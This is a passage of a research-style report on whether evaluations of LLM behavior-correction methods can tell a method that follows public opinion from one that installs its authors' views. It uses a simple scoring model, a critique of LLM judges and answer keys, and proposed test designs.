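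Grok's answers have also varied with the user's political identity. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared how Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July 2026 discussed abortion with simulated users of different political identities. GPT-5.5 scored each answer's stance. The average score fell from 9.24 to 4.41 for strongly liberal users but was 5.05 both times for moderately liberal users. Each average covers only 22 to 44 answers because Grok usually avoided the question. Still, a test with only one kind of user could have found a large political shift or none, depending on which kind it used.

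### How many items are contested?

The evidence does not support even a range for the share of contested items on any subject. Even for AI, where Pew asked experts and the public the same questions, the share depends on which questions a test includes. In six of the ten rows of the Pew table, a majority of one group but less than half of the other gives the listed answer, so a test drawn from the table could have anywhere from none to all of its items contested.

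The two available percentages on rules for chatbot behavior don't measure how far these groups differ from the public. OpenAI's 20% is the rate of disagreement with a model's reading of the rules, on prompts chosen for being subjective. Anthropic's 50% is the share of principles that appear on one list but not the other. The OpenAI exercise does support a rough ordering, in which honesty and fairness are less contested than political persuasion or sexual content. Even a rough ordering for moral and political questions, such as abortion or race, would require researchers' answers to the questions the public was asked, and neither company collected them in its exercise.

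## Can these evaluations detect a method that installs its authors' views?

Most of these evaluations cannot detect such a method, and a test scored against the authors' own policy will favor it over one that follows the public. Calculating the effect for a real evaluation requires the share of contested items, which no study gives, but a small model can show what the effect depends on. The model is an illustration made for this report, not taken from any of the papers, and its numbers are invented.

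### Two methods and one answer key

Suppose a test consists of yes-or-no questions about what is acceptable. The public's answer to each question is the one most people give. The researchers who designed the correction method also have an answer to each question, and theirs differs from the public's on a share $d$ of the questions, called the contested items.

A tracker is a method meant to give the public's answer every time, and a substituter is one meant to give its authors' answer. Training is imperfect, so each method gives its intended answer with probability $f$ and the opposite answer otherwise.

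The test also needs an answer key, or ground truth. Where the authors and the public agree, the key has their shared answer. On a contested item, it has the public's answer with probability $q$ and the authors' answer with probability $1-q$.

Both methods score $f$ on the uncontested items. On a contested item, the tracker can earn the point in two ways. Either the key has the public's answer and the tracker gives it, or the key has the authors' answer and the tracker gives that by mistake. The same reasoning applies to the substituter with the roles reversed, so the expected scores are

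$$S_{\text{track}}=(1-d)f+d\,[\,qf+(1-q)(1-f)\,]$$

$$S_{\text{sub}}=(1-d)f+d\,[\,q(1-f)+(1-q)f\,]$$

Subtracting one from the other removes the uncontested items and leaves

$$S_{\text{track}}-S_{\text{sub}}=d\,(2q-1)(2f-1)$$

Suppose that the authors and the public differ on 15% of the questions and that each method gives its intended answer 90% of the time:

| Answer key on contested items | Tracker | Substituter | Tracker's lead |
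|---|---|---|---|
| Always the authors' answer ($q=0$) | 78% | 90% | −12 points |
| Each side's answer half the time ($q=0.5$) | 84% | 84% | 0 |
| Always the public's answer ($q=1$) | 90% | 78% | 12 points |

A method that installs its authors' views scores higher than one that follows current norms when the answer key is the authors' policy, and lower when the key comes from a perfect survey. Between these cases, at $q=0.5$, the test cannot distinguish the two methods, however many questions it has.

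As long as $f$ is above one half, the winning method depends only on $q$, and the size of its lead depends on $d$ and $f$. Better training therefore makes a bad key more misleading. On Llama 3.1 8B, Sen Sharma and colleagues raised TRACE's policy agreement from 55.9% with 5,000 training pairs to 70.7% with 20,000. Using those percentages as rough values of $f$ and keeping $d$ at 0.15, a tracker scored against the authors' policy would trail a substituter by 1.8 points with the smaller dataset and 6.2 points with the larger one.

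The key's overall accuracy is a poor guide to $q$. Two keys can each match the public on 85% of the questions and still favor different methods. If one key's errors are scattered at random over the whole test, it also matches the public on 85% of the contested items, and the tracker wins by 8.4 points. If the other key is wrong on all the contested items and no others, the tracker loses by 12. Knowing only that a judge agrees with the public 85% of the time is therefore not enough to predict which method it would favor.

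*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that accuracy is a robust measure even when some labels are wrong, provided the chance of a wrong label depends only on the correct answer. Substitution violates that condition because the wrong labels occur on particular questions and match the answers of one of the methods being compared.

### Why beating the old model proves little

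Studies of behavior correction usually compare the corrected model with the original. This is a sensible way to check that the training had an effect, but a method that installs its authors' views can pass easily, even when the answer key is a perfect survey of current norms.

Suppose the old model gives the answers it was trained to give 90% of the time, and those answers match the public's on 70% of the questions. It then scores 66% against a perfect survey (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), so the substituter's 78% looks like solid progress toward public opinion.

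In one sense it is progress, since the corrected model does agree with the public more often. But the average can hide a large move away from the public. Suppose the test has 100 questions, 15 of them contested, and the old model was trained to give the public's answer on 10 of the 15. Against a perfect survey, the scores are:

| Questions | Old model | Substituter | Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 uncontested | 66% | 90% | 90% |
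| 15 contested | 63% | 10% | 90% |
| All 100 | 66% | 78% | 90% |

The substituter gained 12 points overall because it fixed many answers on questions where nobody disputes the right answer. On the contested items, it made a model that had mostly agreed with the public almost never agree with it.

If $m$ is the share of questions on which the old model's intended answer matches the public's, the substituter's gain against a perfect survey is

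$$(2f-1)(1-d-m)$$

A method that installs its authors' views shows a gain whenever the authors agree with the public more often than the old model does. If the old model had the attitudes of 1961, almost any team working today would meet that condition. Beating the old model thus shows that the authors' views are more current than the model's, which few people would have doubted.

Scoring against the authors' policy makes the improvement look even larger. In the same example, the old model matches the authors on 65 questions and scores 62% against their policy. The substituter scores 90%, a gain of 28 points, most of which would disappear if the models were scored against a survey.

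A poor starting model has a similar effect, because lowering $m$ raises every method's gain. Zhang and colleagues report that LANCET reduced harm scores on BeaverTails by an average of 21.1 points compared with the model they had deliberately contaminated. That is a fair measure of repair when the planted data is harmful. But if the planted data had been outdated opinions, a method that replaced them with the researchers' own opinions could have produced an equally large gain.

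A single score also cannot show which answers a method was meant to teach. Against a perfect survey, a substituter that gives its intended answer 90% of the time scores 78%, and so does a tracker that gives its intended answer 78% of the time. A tracker that did so only 75% of the time would score lower than the substituter. A survey score below 100% might therefore mean that the training was unreliable, that it aimed at the wrong answers, or both. Only the scores on contested items would separate these explanations.

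### Authors' policies and LLM judges

When researchers write the policy themselves, $q$ is zero by construction. *The Realignment Problem* treats the new policy as a "programmatic oracle", so the policy defines what counts as correct. GPT-4o may misread it, but those mistakes have no particular tendency to favor the public's views.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects more generally that benchmarking complex alignment problems is circular. It argues that researchers must formalize the "true" objective before they can measure alignment, and that if they could do so reliably, they could train on it directly. This objection seems right for a test with $q=0$, but too strong when the target is public opinion. A survey captures public opinion imperfectly, but its answers come from people outside the research team, and a key with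 $q=0.8$ would still put the tracker ahead.

An LLM judge could have almost any value of $q$. $q$ is near zero if the judge's prompt contains the authors' rule, and may be fairly high if the judge knows the public's view and applies it. Researchers rarely try to find out what $q$ is. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat a judge's outputs as ground truth or correct them with rules of thumb.

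Collecting more verdicts from the same judge does not help. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied judges that compare answers in pairs and prefer elaborate ones. In simplified form, a judge's choices depend on each answer's apparent quality,

$$\phi_i=\theta_i+c\,x_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the real quality of answer $i$, $x_i$ is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, and $c$ is the judge's bias. Suppose an elaborate answer has an apparent quality of 3 and a terse one has 2. The two answers may be equally good, with a bias of 1 making up the difference. Or the elaborate answer may really be better and the judge unbiased. Both explanations predict the same choice in every comparison, so no number of comparisons can decide between them. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, where 26 times as many comparisons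 added no information about the bias.

Their result concerns style, but the algebra doesn't depend on what $x_i$ stands for. Let $x_i$ be 1 when an answer takes the authors' side on a contested question. If the judge keeps choosing such answers, the public may prefer them too, or the judge may share the authors' bias, and its verdicts will look the same either way. For style, Xu and colleagues found two ways to tell these explanations apart. One uses some trusted outside labels, and the other presents the same content both tersely and elaborately. Only the first is available for opinions, because an answer that changes sides no longer has the same content.

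A judge model's agreement with itself can also look like good behavior. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o apply 21 principles for chatbots, one at a time, to pairs of responses. When at least one principle favored a response and none favored the other, GPT-4o's overall choice went against this consensus less than 1% of the time, compared with 14.4% for the human annotators of PKU-SafeRLHF and 28.9% for those of Anthropic-HH.

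Some of those human choices were probably careless, and the annotators were not working from these 21 principles. But GPT-4o supplied both the consensus and the choices tested against it. A study that used GPT-4o's readings as its answer key would rank GPT-4o far above the people whose preferences the datasets record.

### Safety labels, surveys and old texts

Safety labels come from people, but $q$ may still be low because researchers defined the categories those people used and sometimes chose the people for their views. Buyl and colleagues note that OpenAI used agreement with its researchers as one of four criteria for selecting labelers in an early project on learning from human feedback. Selecting annotators this way makes the labels more consistent but lowers $q$, because an annotator who agrees with the researchers on a contested item disagrees with the public.

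The annotators' own priorities matter most where principles conflict. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. An annotator who cares most about referring people to experts will prefer a response that sends the user to a doctor, while one who cares most about reducing anxiety may prefer a reassuring response. In PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic-HH, at least two of the 21 principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of the pairs, so a noticeable share of the labels depended on whose priorities the annotators applied. These percentages don't estimate $d$, because they measure disagreement between principles rather than between researchers and the public.

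A cost model's $q$ is probably close to its annotators' $q$, since Buyl and colleagues found that reward models trained on human preferences could closely reproduce how annotators ranked the principles.

Surveys should have the highest $q$, but their $q$ is not always 1. If 60% of the population supports something, a random sample of 1,000 people will almost certainly show the right majority. If the split is 51 to 49, the sample will show the wrong majority about a quarter of the time, so $q$ is about 0.74 for that question. Nonresponse and old data can lower $q$ further.

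Dropping questions causes a different problem, because it reduces $d$. In the earlier example, dropping 15 of the 20 contested questions from a test of 100 shrinks the tracker's lead against a perfect survey from 16 points to 4.7.

With old texts, $q$ depends on the direction in which the authors differ from the public. Suppose researchers think a chatbot should never praise *Gone with the Wind*, but most people today still admire the film. Old reviews would mostly match the public's view, so a test based on them would catch the substitution, but only by luck. If instead the public had turned against the film and the researchers still loved it, the same reviews would match the researchers' view, and the substituter would score better.

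The table collects these judgments.

| Ground truth | Who sets the answer | Likely $q$ | Would substitution show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' written policy | The research team | 0 | No, the test rewards it |
| LLM judge | The judge's training and the researchers' prompt | Unknown, near 0 if the judge applies the authors' rule | Only by chance |
| Safety labels | Annotators using researchers' categories | Unknown, lower if researchers chose annotators who agree with them | Rarely, since few items are contested |
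| Recent survey | Respondents | Near 1, lower for close splits or heavy nonresponse | Yes, if the contested items stay in and training is reliable |
| Historical text | Past writers and later collectors | Unknown, depends on how the authors differ from the public | Not reliably |

Only part of this rests on published evidence. For TRACE, $q=0$ follows from the study's design. Xu and colleagues proved their result about judges, but only for features such as length and style. The other values of $q$ and the verdicts in the last column are inferences. None of these studies measured $q$ or ran a tracker and a substituter through the same test.

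### "No author is trying to do this"

A natural objection is that the substituter is exaggerated. LANCET and TRACE address a technical problem, and nothing in either paper suggests an intention to spread personal opinions.

That is very likely true, and it matters for how we judge the researchers, but it doesn't change the scores because the formula doesn't include intention.

Unintended substitution can happen because nobody asks whose values the training data represent. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 widely cited papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 91% did not name a specific group of people whose values the AI should follow, and 79% did not define or describe values at all. Readers agreed about 80% of the time on whether a paper named a group, so that result is reasonably firm. They agreed only 51% of the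 time on whether a paper treated values as static, so the finding that 53% did is much weaker.

Even when a paper names no group, the values it uses come from someone. Smart and colleagues quote an OpenAI paper that was unusually direct about this. It says the procedure aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers", not with human values in any broader sense. The researchers had no hidden purpose, but a reader who saw only the scores could not have worked out whose preferences they had used.

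The word "authors" is too narrow, as the objection shows. If GPT-4o sorts the training pairs, the trained model may end up with GPT-4o's views. The arithmetic is the same for any group or system whose answers replace the public's, as long as $d$ and $q$ refer to those answers.

### "Most safety norms are not contested"

A stronger objection is that $d$ is tiny in practice. Researchers and the public both oppose human trafficking, fraud and instructions for making bombs. If they differ on only 2% of the questions, the tracker scores 88.4% against the authors' policy and the substituter scores 90%, a 1.6-point gap that few people would worry about.

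Gupta and colleagues write that existing benchmarks mostly track refusals or predefined safety violations, and do not reveal how a model handles controversial issues. Most studies use safety tests of this kind. A method that passes one has shown something useful, and substituting its authors' views for current norms would probably have had little effect on the result.

But a small $d$ also means that the test provides almost no evidence about substitution. If the methods' mistakes are independent, even a perfect survey would need about 3,000 questions for the tracker's lead to reach twice its standard error when $d=0.02$, compared with about 75 when $d=0.15$. A test on uncontested norms therefore can't show that a method follows the public on contested ones.

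The share of contested items in the whole test may also be the wrong measure. A correction is meant to change answers where norms have moved, and people probably disagree more about those norms than about bank robbery. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the public has changed its mind on 20 of them since the old model was trained. If the authors and the public now differ only on 10 of those 20, $d$ is only 1%, and with a perfect survey, the tracker would lead by just 0.8 points. Yet the substituter would be aiming at the wrong answer on half of the questions that prompted the update.

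Like *The Realignment Problem*, Zhang and colleagues aim to keep models up to date with changing norms, and the objection is also hard to reconcile with that aim. If changing norms are a large part of what these methods are for, $d$ is not negligible. If they are a small part, the evaluations are sound, but they test something narrower, which is whether a model can learn a new rule or unlearn harmful behavior.

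### What the model leaves out

The model records only which view has a majority, not how large that majority is, so it would miss the growth in support for army rule in Bangladesh. Researchers who think army rule is bad would agree with the majority there, so the question would count as uncontested. A method that trained a model to treat support for army rule as a fringe view would pass this test while misrepresenting the views of more than a third of the country.

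The model also treats each question separately, whereas real errors come in clusters. A judge might take the authors' side on every question about abortion and the public's side on every question about remote work. Its average $q$ could be 0.5, and the formula would still give the right expected result for a test with equal numbers of questions on each topic. But the substituter would score higher in a study that asked only about abortion, and the tracker would score higher in one that asked only about remote work, so two honest teams using the same judge could reach opposite conclusions.

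Training may fail in clusters too. Only the value of $f$ on contested items affects the difference between the methods, and those items may well be harder for a model to learn, for example because its original training data were full of the old view. If $f$ were 0.9 on most questions but 0.6 on contested ones, the tracker's lead when scored against a perfect survey would fall from 12 points to 3, though its overall score would still look healthy at 85.5%.

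Finally, the model assumes a single public. Suppose the researchers' view on telling cancer patients matches the majority view in one country but not in another. Even a perfect survey of the first country would detect no problem with their method. For users in the second country, that survey would be an answer key with $q=0$ on this question.

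## What test would separate tracking the public from substituting for it?

A test can show whether a method tracks the public's views or substitutes the researchers' own only if it scores answers against the public's views and includes enough questions on which the researchers and the public disagree. Researchers could build such a test by running their method with the opposite policy, scoring it on contested items, showing its answers to people who have not read the policy, or testing it on a change in opinion that a survey recorded.

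### Running the method in reverse

In an opposite-policy control, researchers run the same method and evaluation twice, reversing the policy the second time. For example, they could use TRACE to teach a model that remote work is normal, then start again and teach that it is unprofessional. GPT-4o would score each model against its own policy. If both scores are about 70%, the score measures obedience to whoever wrote the policy and can't be cited as evidence about public opinion. This would not be a fault in TRACE, since a good training method should be able to teach either rule.

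The control reveals more if researchers also score both models against the public's answers. In the earlier illustration, the authors and the public differ on 15% of yes-or-no questions, and a trained model gives its intended answer 90% of the time:

| Answer key | Authors' policy | Opposite policy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own policy | 90% | 90% |
| The public, all questions | 78% | 22% |
| The public, contested items only | 10% | 90% |

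On the questions in dispute, the opposite policy was much closer to the public than the authors were. The middle row seems to support the authors because they agree with the public on most questions.

The same algorithm can train a model to take either side of an issue. For *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues had a language model write a supportive and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts on 11 topics. One version of the training data marked the supportive response as better, and the other reversed the labels. The researchers then asked the trained models 550 questions and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and found 92% agreement.

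The table shows how many percentage points DPO added to the stance it was training.

| Topic | Llama 3 3B, support | Llama 3 3B, oppose | Qwen3 4B, support | Qwen3 4B, oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 84 | 90 | 85 | 62 |
| Immigration | 53 | 46 | 56 | 16 |
| Action on climate change | 44 | 57 | 37 | 8 |
| Death penalty | 30 | 81 | 16 | 50 |
| Racism | −7 | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| Average of all 11 topics | 42 | 49 | 44 | 23 |

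Swapping the labels was enough to make the same Llama model's responses firmly support or firmly oppose abortion. The experiment was about how training changes values, so it did not compare either result with public opinion.

The Qwen columns show how the control could mislead. On average, that model moved about twice as far toward support as toward opposition. According to Bhatia and colleagues, DPO strengthens a stance the starting model already favors, but may move the model only partway toward a stance it doesn't favor. A lower score under the opposite policy might therefore reflect the starting model's leanings, so it would not show that the public prefers the original policy. Repeating the control with a second starting model would help check this.

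The control is also uninformative if training barely changes the model in either direction. PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, moved Llama's stance on immigration by 8 points toward opposition and not at all toward support. Training on Anthropic-HH and another popular preference dataset also hardly moved the models' values, because the preferred and rejected responses usually took similar stances. Reversing the labels in such data would mostly reverse preferences about style.

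The main drawback of this control is that it requires a second round of labelling and training. It can also be unsafe, because reversing a rule against fraud would produce a model that helps with fraud. Researchers should therefore limit the control to questions where either answer would be safe. Zhang and colleagues ran half of this control when they reversed LANCET's training objective, but they did not compare either version with public opinion.

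### Scoring the contested items

In a more direct test, each researcher privately answers the test questions before the correction, and the team files the answers where nobody can change them. A polling organization then asks a fresh probability sample of the public the same questions. The contested items are those on which the team's majority answer differs from the public's.

How many questions this takes depends on how the test uses them. Suppose we want an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a tracker and a substituter (80% power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (5% significance). Both methods answer the same questions, so we can use a paired test, which looks at the difference between their scores on each question. The number of questions is approximately

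$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{s-\delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the tracker's expected lead, and $s$ is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two methods matches the key. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power.

Suppose each method gives its intended answer 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. On uncontested items, the two methods give different answers when exactly one is right, which happens 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. On contested items, they give different answers when both are right or both are wrong by their own standards, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If 15% of the items are contested, the overall share on which the methods differ is $s$ = 0.85 × 0.18 + 0.15 × 0.82 = 0.276. The lead follows from the score formula for the two methods.

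| Test | Key sides with the public on contested items | $\delta$ | $s$ | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Always | 0.12 | 0.276 | 143 |
| Mixed | 70% of the time | 0.048 | 0.276 | About 930 |
| Contested only | 70% of the time | 0.32 | 0.82 | About 55 |

If the answer key matches the public's majority 70% of the time, a mixed test needs about 930 questions instead of 143. Using only contested questions cuts that to about 55. A 70% match is realistic for a small panel. If the public splits 60 to 40 on a question, the majority among five randomly chosen people matches the public's majority 68% of the time, and the majority among 25 people matches it 85% of the time.

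Finding the 55 contested items adds to the work. If 15% of questions are contested, someone would have to screen about 370 to find them, or about 2,750 if only 2% are. The calculation of 55 assumes that errors are independent. If the items came from five topics, with 11 items each and a correlation of 0.2 between score differences on the same topic, the requirement would triple (1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3) to about 165.

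Researchers can also use this design without building a substituter. On a contested yes-or-no question, a model gives either the public's answer or the authors', so they can test one corrected model's answers against an even split. This takes about 75 contested items under the same assumptions, including the 70% key.

The test shouldn't use the same survey responses to select items and to score them. On a question that divides the public almost evenly, a sample may show the wrong majority by chance. The question would then look contested when it isn't, and the test would penalize a model for giving the public's real answer. Selecting the items with half of the respondents and scoring them with the other half avoids this.

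A model that simply contradicted the researchers who built it would do well on contested items, so the uncontested items need a separate score. Researchers could also cheat by recording answers they don't believe, although they would have to guess the public's answers to benefit. If GPT-4o sorts the training data, researchers need to record its answers too, since those may be the ones that replace the public's.

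Anthropic's 2023 experiment with a public constitution was fairly close to this design, but it did not single out the questions where the company's employees and the public disagreed.

### A panel that has not seen the policy

A model's multiple-choice answers may not match the advice it gives in conversation, but a blind panel can judge that advice directly. Panelists drawn at random from the population see a user's question and two responses in random order, one from the original model and one from the corrected model. They don't know which model wrote which response, and they don't see the policy.

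TRACE's annotators also didn't know which model wrote each response, but they were asked to choose the one that best followed the new policy. Without the policy, the comparison would measure people's opinions instead of compliance. Each member could say which response they find more acceptable and which they think most people in their country would find more acceptable. The second answer matters because people may be wrong about what others think, as in Riyadh.

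With 500 people each judging one pair, the standard error of the overall preference is about 2.2 percentage points. Recruiting them costs much more than running GPT-4o, but the panel only has to judge contested items. A cheaper panel of online workers would still judge blind, but might not resemble the public.

Even a representative panel may respond to the wrong feature of an answer. TRACE's corrected answer on abortion was longer than the old one and cited sources, so people might prefer it without sharing any view it conveys. Researchers could reduce this problem by editing the two answers to a similar length and format. They could also ask panel members which side each answer takes, to learn whether they noticed a difference in substance.

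OpenAI's exercise had the main feature of this design, because participants had not read the Model Spec, but it did not test whether correcting a model brought it closer to the public.

### Testing on opinion that really changed

Repeated surveys could supply the data on outdated norms that Zhang and colleagues lacked when they tested LANCET. Researchers would train a model on the answers from one survey wave, so they know which opinions it starts with. They would then correct the model without looking at a later wave, and check its new answers against that wave. Saha and colleagues' 10,360 pairs of older and newer survey answers could provide many of the questions.

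The test should include some questions on which opinion kept moving, some on which it reversed, and some on which it stood still. In the invented example below, support for three practices changes over three waves, and the starting model matches the second wave. The last three columns give the error, in percentage points, of a method that leaves the model unchanged, one that continues the previous trend, and one that always adds 10 points in the direction its authors favor.

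| Support in waves 1, 2 and 3 | No change | Continue the trend | Push toward the authors' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 50%, 60% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 40%, 50%, 40% | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the test included only the first question, the last two methods would look perfect. Both fail on the reversal, and researchers can tell them apart by the question on which opinion did not change. With several waves, researchers could also apply the shuffling test that Daryani and colleagues used to check whether a model gets the timing right.

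This design is fairly cheap because most of the data already exist, but the later survey answers may be in the model's training data, and the researchers may know the results when they write their policy. It is safest to compare the model's answers with a survey wave that nobody has seen. For example, a team could file its corrected model's answers before the next release of the World Values Survey and then score them against the new data.

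Researchers need a threshold for deciding that opinion has moved, because small changes between survey waves can be sampling error. If two waves each survey 1,000 people and support is 60% in both, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so a 3-point shift could easily be chance. Survey organizations also sometimes change how they contact people between waves, which can look like a change in opinion.

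Son and colleagues' method for learning from dated preferences seems the best candidate for this test, because its training data can include real survey dates instead of the invented ones in their experiments.

### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

All four designs need human answers, which are expensive. Researchers can collect fewer of them by using prediction-powered inference, the method Wei and Zhu use to combine surveys and predictions. Here, an LLM judge supplies the predictions by scoring a large number of responses, and people score only a small random sample.

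Suppose a judge finds 80% of 10,000 responses acceptable. On 200 others, it accepts 82% and people accept 70%, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 12 = 68%. If the judge and the people disagree on 20% of the 200, the standard error is about 3.1 points, compared with 3.2 for the human scores alone, so the 10,000 extra verdicts add almost no precision. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its scores correlate poorly with people's. Here, it would make the estimate about as precise as one from 260 human labels alone.

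Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this result is quite general. If the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method of correcting the judge's scores can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In tests on two benchmarks, they saw larger savings only when strong judges evaluated much weaker models. In behavior correction, if the correction works and the model then reflects current public opinion more accurately than an outdated judge does, using that judge will save little human labeling.

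Human labels are still needed when a judge has a high agreement rate, because a judge that agrees with people on 85% of a model's responses can still misstate that model's score by up to 15 points in either direction. In the earlier illustration, a judge that always agrees with the authors scores the substituter 12 points too high and the tracker 12 points too low, so each model needs its own correction.

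The correction also fixes only the average that researchers apply it to. On contested items, the same judge overrates the substituter by 80 points, and a random sample of 200 responses would include only about 30 on these items. Researchers who want a precise score on contested items should take a separate human sample from them, and decide how to choose it before looking at the results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of the method in AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier preferences, although newer versions relax this.

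Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the judge's two error rates instead. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of the responses that people find acceptable and rejects a share $r$ of those that they don't, the corrected score is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+r-1}{a+r-1}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share that the judge accepts. With $a=0.9$ and $r=0.7$, a raw score of 66% becomes 60%. For a raw score of 70%, the formula for the margin of error implies that researchers would need about 540 human labels to get a 95% confidence interval 10 points wide.

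This correction can work even if the mix of acceptable and unacceptable responses differs between the human sample and the test, which can bias prediction-powered inference. But the judge must still make errors at the same rates in both, so a team that measured those rates on questions about bank robbery could not rely on them for questions about abortion. Lee and colleagues also assume that people agree or that some rule settles their disagreements. If the public splits 60 to 40, prediction-powered inference is more suitable because it can estimate average approval from one randomly chosen person's verdict on each response.

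### When can a judge replace a person?

Researchers may instead want to know whether they can use a judge's labels without correcting each score. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduced a test for this that requires at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the judge match the remaining people. The judge passes if, after a small allowance for being cheaper, it does significantly better than at least half of the people.

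The original version works best when the same people label every item, which is rarely practical in a large survey. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, swaps one for the judge's label, and measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if the evidence shows that the swap raises disagreement by less than 10%. With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. The test often needed only about 100 items.

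This test works poorly for contested norms. Omar and colleagues recommend using it only when alpha among people is at least 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can start to pass when alpha falls below 0.1. If the public splits 60 to 40 on every question, with "yes" winning half of them and "no" the other half, alpha is only 0.04. Reaching 0.2 would take a split of about 72 to 28, so the test is unsuitable for many of the questions on which researchers most need to know what the public thinks.

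A judge can also pass by matching the majority while misrepresenting a smaller group. When Omar and colleagues pooled all the annotators in a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four judges passed. When they tested 13 demographic groups separately, only one of the four passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

Neither test can detect an error the judge shares with the people it is compared to. If a team recruits annotators who share its views on army rule, a judge with those views will pass easily, but the result won't be evidence of what people in Bangladesh think.
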